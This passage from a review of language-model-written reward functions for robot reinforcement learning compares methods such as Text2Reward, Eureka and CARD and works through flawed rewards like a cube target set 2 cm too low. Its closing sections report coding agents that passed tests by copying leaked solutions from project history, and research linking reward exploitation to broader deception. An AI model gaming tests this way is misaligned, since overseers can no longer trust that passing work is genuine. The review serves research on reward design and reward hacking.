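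*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) has the most careful comparison of such systems. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic tested six of them, using Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards, and gave all but CARD nearly the same amount of training. CARD used about a tenth as many simulated steps as the others and scored lower, but by less than the researchers expected. They also implemented Text2Reward but did not include it in the comparison.

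They also repeated the comparison between feedback and extra attempts, using Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks with 16 programs per search. On seven tasks, it made little difference whether the language model wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. On the other three, including Drawer Open, a single round of 16 did worst. Feedback seems to help mainly where first drafts don't already solve the task.

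*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) compares Text2Reward with Eureka and human-written rewards on the benchmarks from the Eureka paper. On 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, Text2Reward had a success rate of 56.9%, against 55.3% for Eureka and 45.9% for human-written rewards. Mo does not name the language model or describe what feedback Text2Reward received, so its small lead over Eureka is weak evidence that it is better.

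For single drafts, the most direct recent evidence comes from outside robotics. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares one-shot rewards, revised rewards and hand-written ones in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. These are the success rates on three of them:

| Task | One-shot | After revision | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
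| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Revision helped on all three tasks, although the KeyCorridor results varied a lot between seeds. On LavaGap, an agent with no added reward succeeded 64.4% of the time, more often than with any of the three rewards. On Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, a one-shot reward was enough to raise success from 65% to 77%.

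## When a generated reward asks for the wrong behaviour

A trained robot can fail for three reasons. First, the reward program may be broken, which the automatic check usually catches before training starts. Second, the reward may be sound, so that the intended outcome earns the most, but the robot never learns to reach it. Third, the reward may be misspecified, so that the wrong behaviour earns the most. More training may fix the second problem, but with a misspecified reward it only makes the robot better at the wrong task.

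You can tell a learning problem from a misspecified reward by comparing what the code would give for the intended outcome with what it gave for the robot's actual behaviour. In Stack Cube, the first reward gave 5 per step for a finished stack and 3 for holding on to the cube, so the robot that never let go mainly had a learning problem.

Training several times on the same program also helps show whether the reward is at fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* separates variation between reward programs from variation between training runs. On the DoorKey grid world, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between programs and only 0.3 between runs, so a failure there almost certainly meant a bad program. In simulated robot control, differences between training runs mattered more, so a single failed run is weaker evidence against the reward.

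### A cube held two centimetres too low

The zero-shot reward for Lift Cube sets the target height 2 cm too low. The robot has to raise a 4 cm cube by 20 cm. The cube's centre starts 2 cm above the table, so it has to reach 22 cm, but GPT-4's code compares its height with 20 cm. The values below are the rewards per step for a motionless arm gripping the cube, calculated from the code that Xie and colleagues print.

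| Height of the cube's centre | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm (on the table) | 0.128 | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| 20 cm (just too low) | 0.200 | 2.90 | 2.15 |
| 22 cm (success) | 0.194 | 5 | 2.25 |

With the zero-shot reward, the robot earns the most reward by holding the cube 2 cm below the height that counts as success. GPT-4 added a bonus for lifting the cube above 20 cm, but the bonus offsets only a quarter of the penalty for missing the target height.

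The few-shot and expert-written rewards both account for the size of the cube and give success the highest reward. Success also requires the arm to be still, but the expert-written reward gives the robot almost no incentive to stop. With the cube at the right height, a moving arm earns practically the same 2.25 as a still one. The few-shot reward avoids this problem by rising from 3 to 5 when the arm is still.

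The height error may not have mattered much. It lowers the reward by 0.006 per step, no more than the penalty for a moderate arm movement, so a trained arm could easily end up above 22 cm anyway. The expert-written reward without its conditions has the right target height but did only about as well as the zero-shot reward, which also suggests that the height was not the main problem. Correcting the height and retraining would show how much the error mattered.

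### Flaws that the robots did not exploit

The zero-shot reward for Open Cabinet Door looks worse on paper. It gives the robot a bonus of 1 per step whenever the door is still, even if the door is shut. If the door has to turn 1.4 radians (about 80 degrees) and the gripper is at the handle, the robot earns 0.44 per step for a motionless shut door and 1 for a motionless open one, before the penalty on actions. An open door correctly earns more than a shut one, but halfway through opening the door the robot earns −0.28, because it loses the stillness bonus while the door is moving.

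A robot that discounts future rewards might never accept that loss. With SAC's discount factor of 0.95, opening the door at a steady speed is worthwhile only if it takes 11 steps or fewer. GPT-4 wrote the same program for Open Cabinet Drawer, where the incentive to open is even weaker. A drawer's position is measured in metres, so pulling it out by 30 cm adds only 0.12 per step, compared with a bonus of 1 for leaving it alone.

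The robot opened the door anyway, most likely because "still" is loosely defined. In the expert-written reward, the door counts as still if it moves at no more than 0.1 metres per second and turns at no more than 1 radian per second. If the function in GPT-4's code uses similar limits, the robot can open the door slowly and keep the bonus throughout.

Two other printed rewards have flaws that did no visible harm. In Push Chair, the chair must end up within 15 cm of its target, but the few-shot reward stops encouraging the robot to push once the chair is within 30 cm. A chair 25 cm away therefore earns as much as one at the target. The robot still solved the task reliably. The reward for Hopper's back flip has no term for body rotation. It rewards fast movement of the foot joint, which GPT-4's comment describes as a sign of a flip, so Hopper could earn just as much by moving its foot rapidly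 back and forth while travelling forward. Text2Reward nevertheless reports a back flip in every test episode.

Reading a reward program can show that it would reward a bad behaviour, but not whether the robot will find that behaviour. That depends on what the robot happens to try during training, so a reward that works well with one algorithm may still produce the bad behaviour with another algorithm or in a longer run.

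### What the success test leaves out

The few-shot reward for Open Cabinet Door beat the expert-written one. It left out the expert's last stage, which penalizes the door's speed once the door is open far enough and adds a bonus of 1 for keeping it still. Xie and colleagues say that the omission made the task easier to learn and that the robot finished it slightly differently.

This result is meaningful because the success test takes the door's movement into account. *ManiSkill2* (Gu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark's own paper, requires the door to be open to at least 90% of its range and still. The few-shot policy met the stillness requirement without being trained for it, perhaps because friction stopped the door or because the reward kept the gripper close to the handle. For this test, the drawbacks of the expert reward's last stage outweighed its benefits, though someone who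 needs the door to stay put might still want it.

The same test also doesn't check how the robot opens a cabinet, an example Xie and colleagues use to explain why feedback is necessary. The robot can pull the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. Mu, Ling and colleagues (2021) state in *ManiSkill*, an earlier version of the benchmark, that either way counts as success. A robot that pulls every door open by its edge could therefore have a success rate of 100%, so a separate success rate exposes reward hacking only if the test includes whatever the robot is neglecting.

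### Reading the code and watching the robot

A person can notice a robot pulling on the edge of a door and tell GPT-4 that the robot should use the handle. It is much harder to see that a robot has lifted a cube 2 cm too low. The learning curve might show that the robot rarely succeeds even though it seems to lift the cube, but it wouldn't show why.

Someone who reads the code can easily see the mistake. Text2Reward's feedback procedure does not involve reading the code, and people who cannot program would need someone else to read it for them. Reading the code and watching the videos together seems better than either check alone. An engineer can calculate the reward for a few situations, as in the tables above, including near misses as well as obvious failures. The videos then show which of the possible problems actually occur.

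The shaping theorem does not cover free-form rewards, so even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that bonuses repeated at every step are riskier than one-time bonuses, because they can give the robot a reason to put off finishing and keep collecting them.

The same study tried to automate the diagnosis. Its software warns the language model when an agent earns a high reward (above 0.5 on average) but succeeds less than 20% of the time. The warning is sensible for tasks with a clear finish, but it raised false alarms on running and hopping tasks, which have no set criterion for success, and the researchers had to switch it off.

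The researchers recovered much of the improvement by listing common reward mistakes in the prompt, without diagnosing the particular program. They then gave three language models the same advice in advance and tested whether revision after a trial run still helped. After correction for multiple tests, none of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit. A list of known mistakes takes almost no effort to add to a prompt like Text2Reward's, so it is worth including even if a person will review the code.

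### Testing a reward on recorded episodes

CARD's check that recorded successes outrank recorded failures addresses misspecification directly. A trajectory is the record of one episode, including the robot's states and actions. Software can replay old trajectories through a new reward function and calculate what each would have earned. Sun and colleagues call a reward order-preserving if the worst successful trajectory scores higher than the best failed one:

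min over successes of (1/T) Σ γᵗrₜ > max over failures of (1/T) Σ γᵗrₜ

Here T is the length of the trajectory and rₜ is the reward at step t. Many episodes end on success, so a long failure could collect more total reward just by lasting longer. Dividing by T is meant to prevent this. In practice CARD relaxes the rule and accepts the reward if successful trajectories score higher than failed ones more than 80% of the time.

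On Door Unlock, GPT-4's first revision did not change the robot's performance. For the second revision, CARD gave GPT-4 the results of the ranking test, and GPT-4 added a bonus of 10 for completing the task. The success rate then rose considerably. Performance dropped on each of the three Meta-World tasks where Sun's team removed this kind of feedback.

The test depends heavily on which failures have been recorded. If the robot never gripped the cube in any of the failed Lift Cube trajectories, the zero-shot reward would pass easily. It would fail only if the failures included a trajectory in which the robot held the cube at 20 cm. CARD also cannot test the first program, because no trajectories exist yet. If the robot always fails, there are no successes to compare with the failures.

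Another problem with the printed formula is that it discounts rewards before dividing by the number of steps. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step. With γ at 0.95, a success lasting 50 steps scores 0.37 and a failure lasting 200 steps scores 0.10. The reward would pass the test even though it does not distinguish success from failure. An undiscounted average would avoid this.

### Comparing rewards while the robot is learning

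Even a good reward can look bad if the robot is not yet skilled enough to benefit from it. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards by copying a partly trained policy, training each copy briefly on a different reward, and scoring all the copies on the same measure of task success. Because every copy starts from the same policy, a lucky start cannot favour one of the rewards.

Their main test was FrankaCabinet, a simulated robot-arm task, with three hand-designed candidate rewards. They compared the rewards at four points in training, letting the copies train for another 50, 100, 200 or 400 updates. A comparison counted as informative if most repeated trials had the same winner and its lead was clearly above zero.

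| Updates before the comparison | Informative comparisons, out of four |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 1,500 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings are unreliable while the policy is weak. The results at 500 updates support this, but those at 2,000 show that rankings can be unclear even when the policy is more experienced. The ranking can also depend on the length of the trial. At 1,500 updates, one reward did better in the trials of 50 and 100 updates and another did better in the trial of 400, though all three trials counted as informative.

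The researchers also tried changing the reward during training. The robot started with a dense reward for a short warm-up and then switched to one closer to the real task. These are the average success scores over eight seeds:

| Training | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward from the start, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Warm-up, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |

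The extra training in the second row uses as much computation as comparing the rewards would. That training accounts for about 70% of the apparent gain in peak performance, and the difference in peak between the first and third rows could easily be chance (p = 0.305). The warm-up's advantage is clearer at the end of training, when the other robots had lost nearly all their skill.

With rewards written by a language model, the same warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. Someone using Text2Reward might therefore reject a good reward program because it was used too early in training, or keep using one after the early stage where it helps. These comparisons rely on a measure of success, so they would not reveal that a robot was opening doors by the edge unless that measure detected it.

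### Reward hacking in language models

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning face a similar problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. The Lift Cube reward fits this definition. They also argue that any scoring method reduces a complicated goal to a few measurable features, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the same result, much as ManiSkill's test does not distinguish the handle from the edge of the door. Harder training makes such gaps more dangerous because the model gets better at finding them.

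Rewards for language models usually take a different form, however. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model typically receives no reward until its answer is complete, and developers commonly set the discount factor to 1. This makes it less of a concern that an immediate loss will outweigh a later gain, as it did in the cabinet-door reward. The problem could return when developers score individual steps of reasoning. The score may come from a fixed rule such as a software test, from another language model, or from a neural network trained on people's preferences. Only the fixed rule can be read and corrected like Text2Reward's code.

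A language model acting as an agent may also be able to tamper with the test or find the answers, whereas Text2Reward's policies only move a simulated robot and cannot open the file that contains the reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that recovered the correct solution from a project's stored history or from leftover copies of the finished code. In one early training run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts in one coding environment and in 42.84% of attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed the leaked solutions and protected the test files. Rewriting the reward formula would not have been enough, because the agents were passing the tests with copied code.

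Wang and colleagues also review evidence that language models that learn to exploit a reward can go on to misbehave more broadly, including through deception. They link this to a model's ability to reason about how it is being evaluated. The small control policies in Text2Reward lack this ability. GPT-4 has it, but it only writes the reward code and is not trained on the result, so a flaw in the code affects the robot's behaviour without changing GPT-4.
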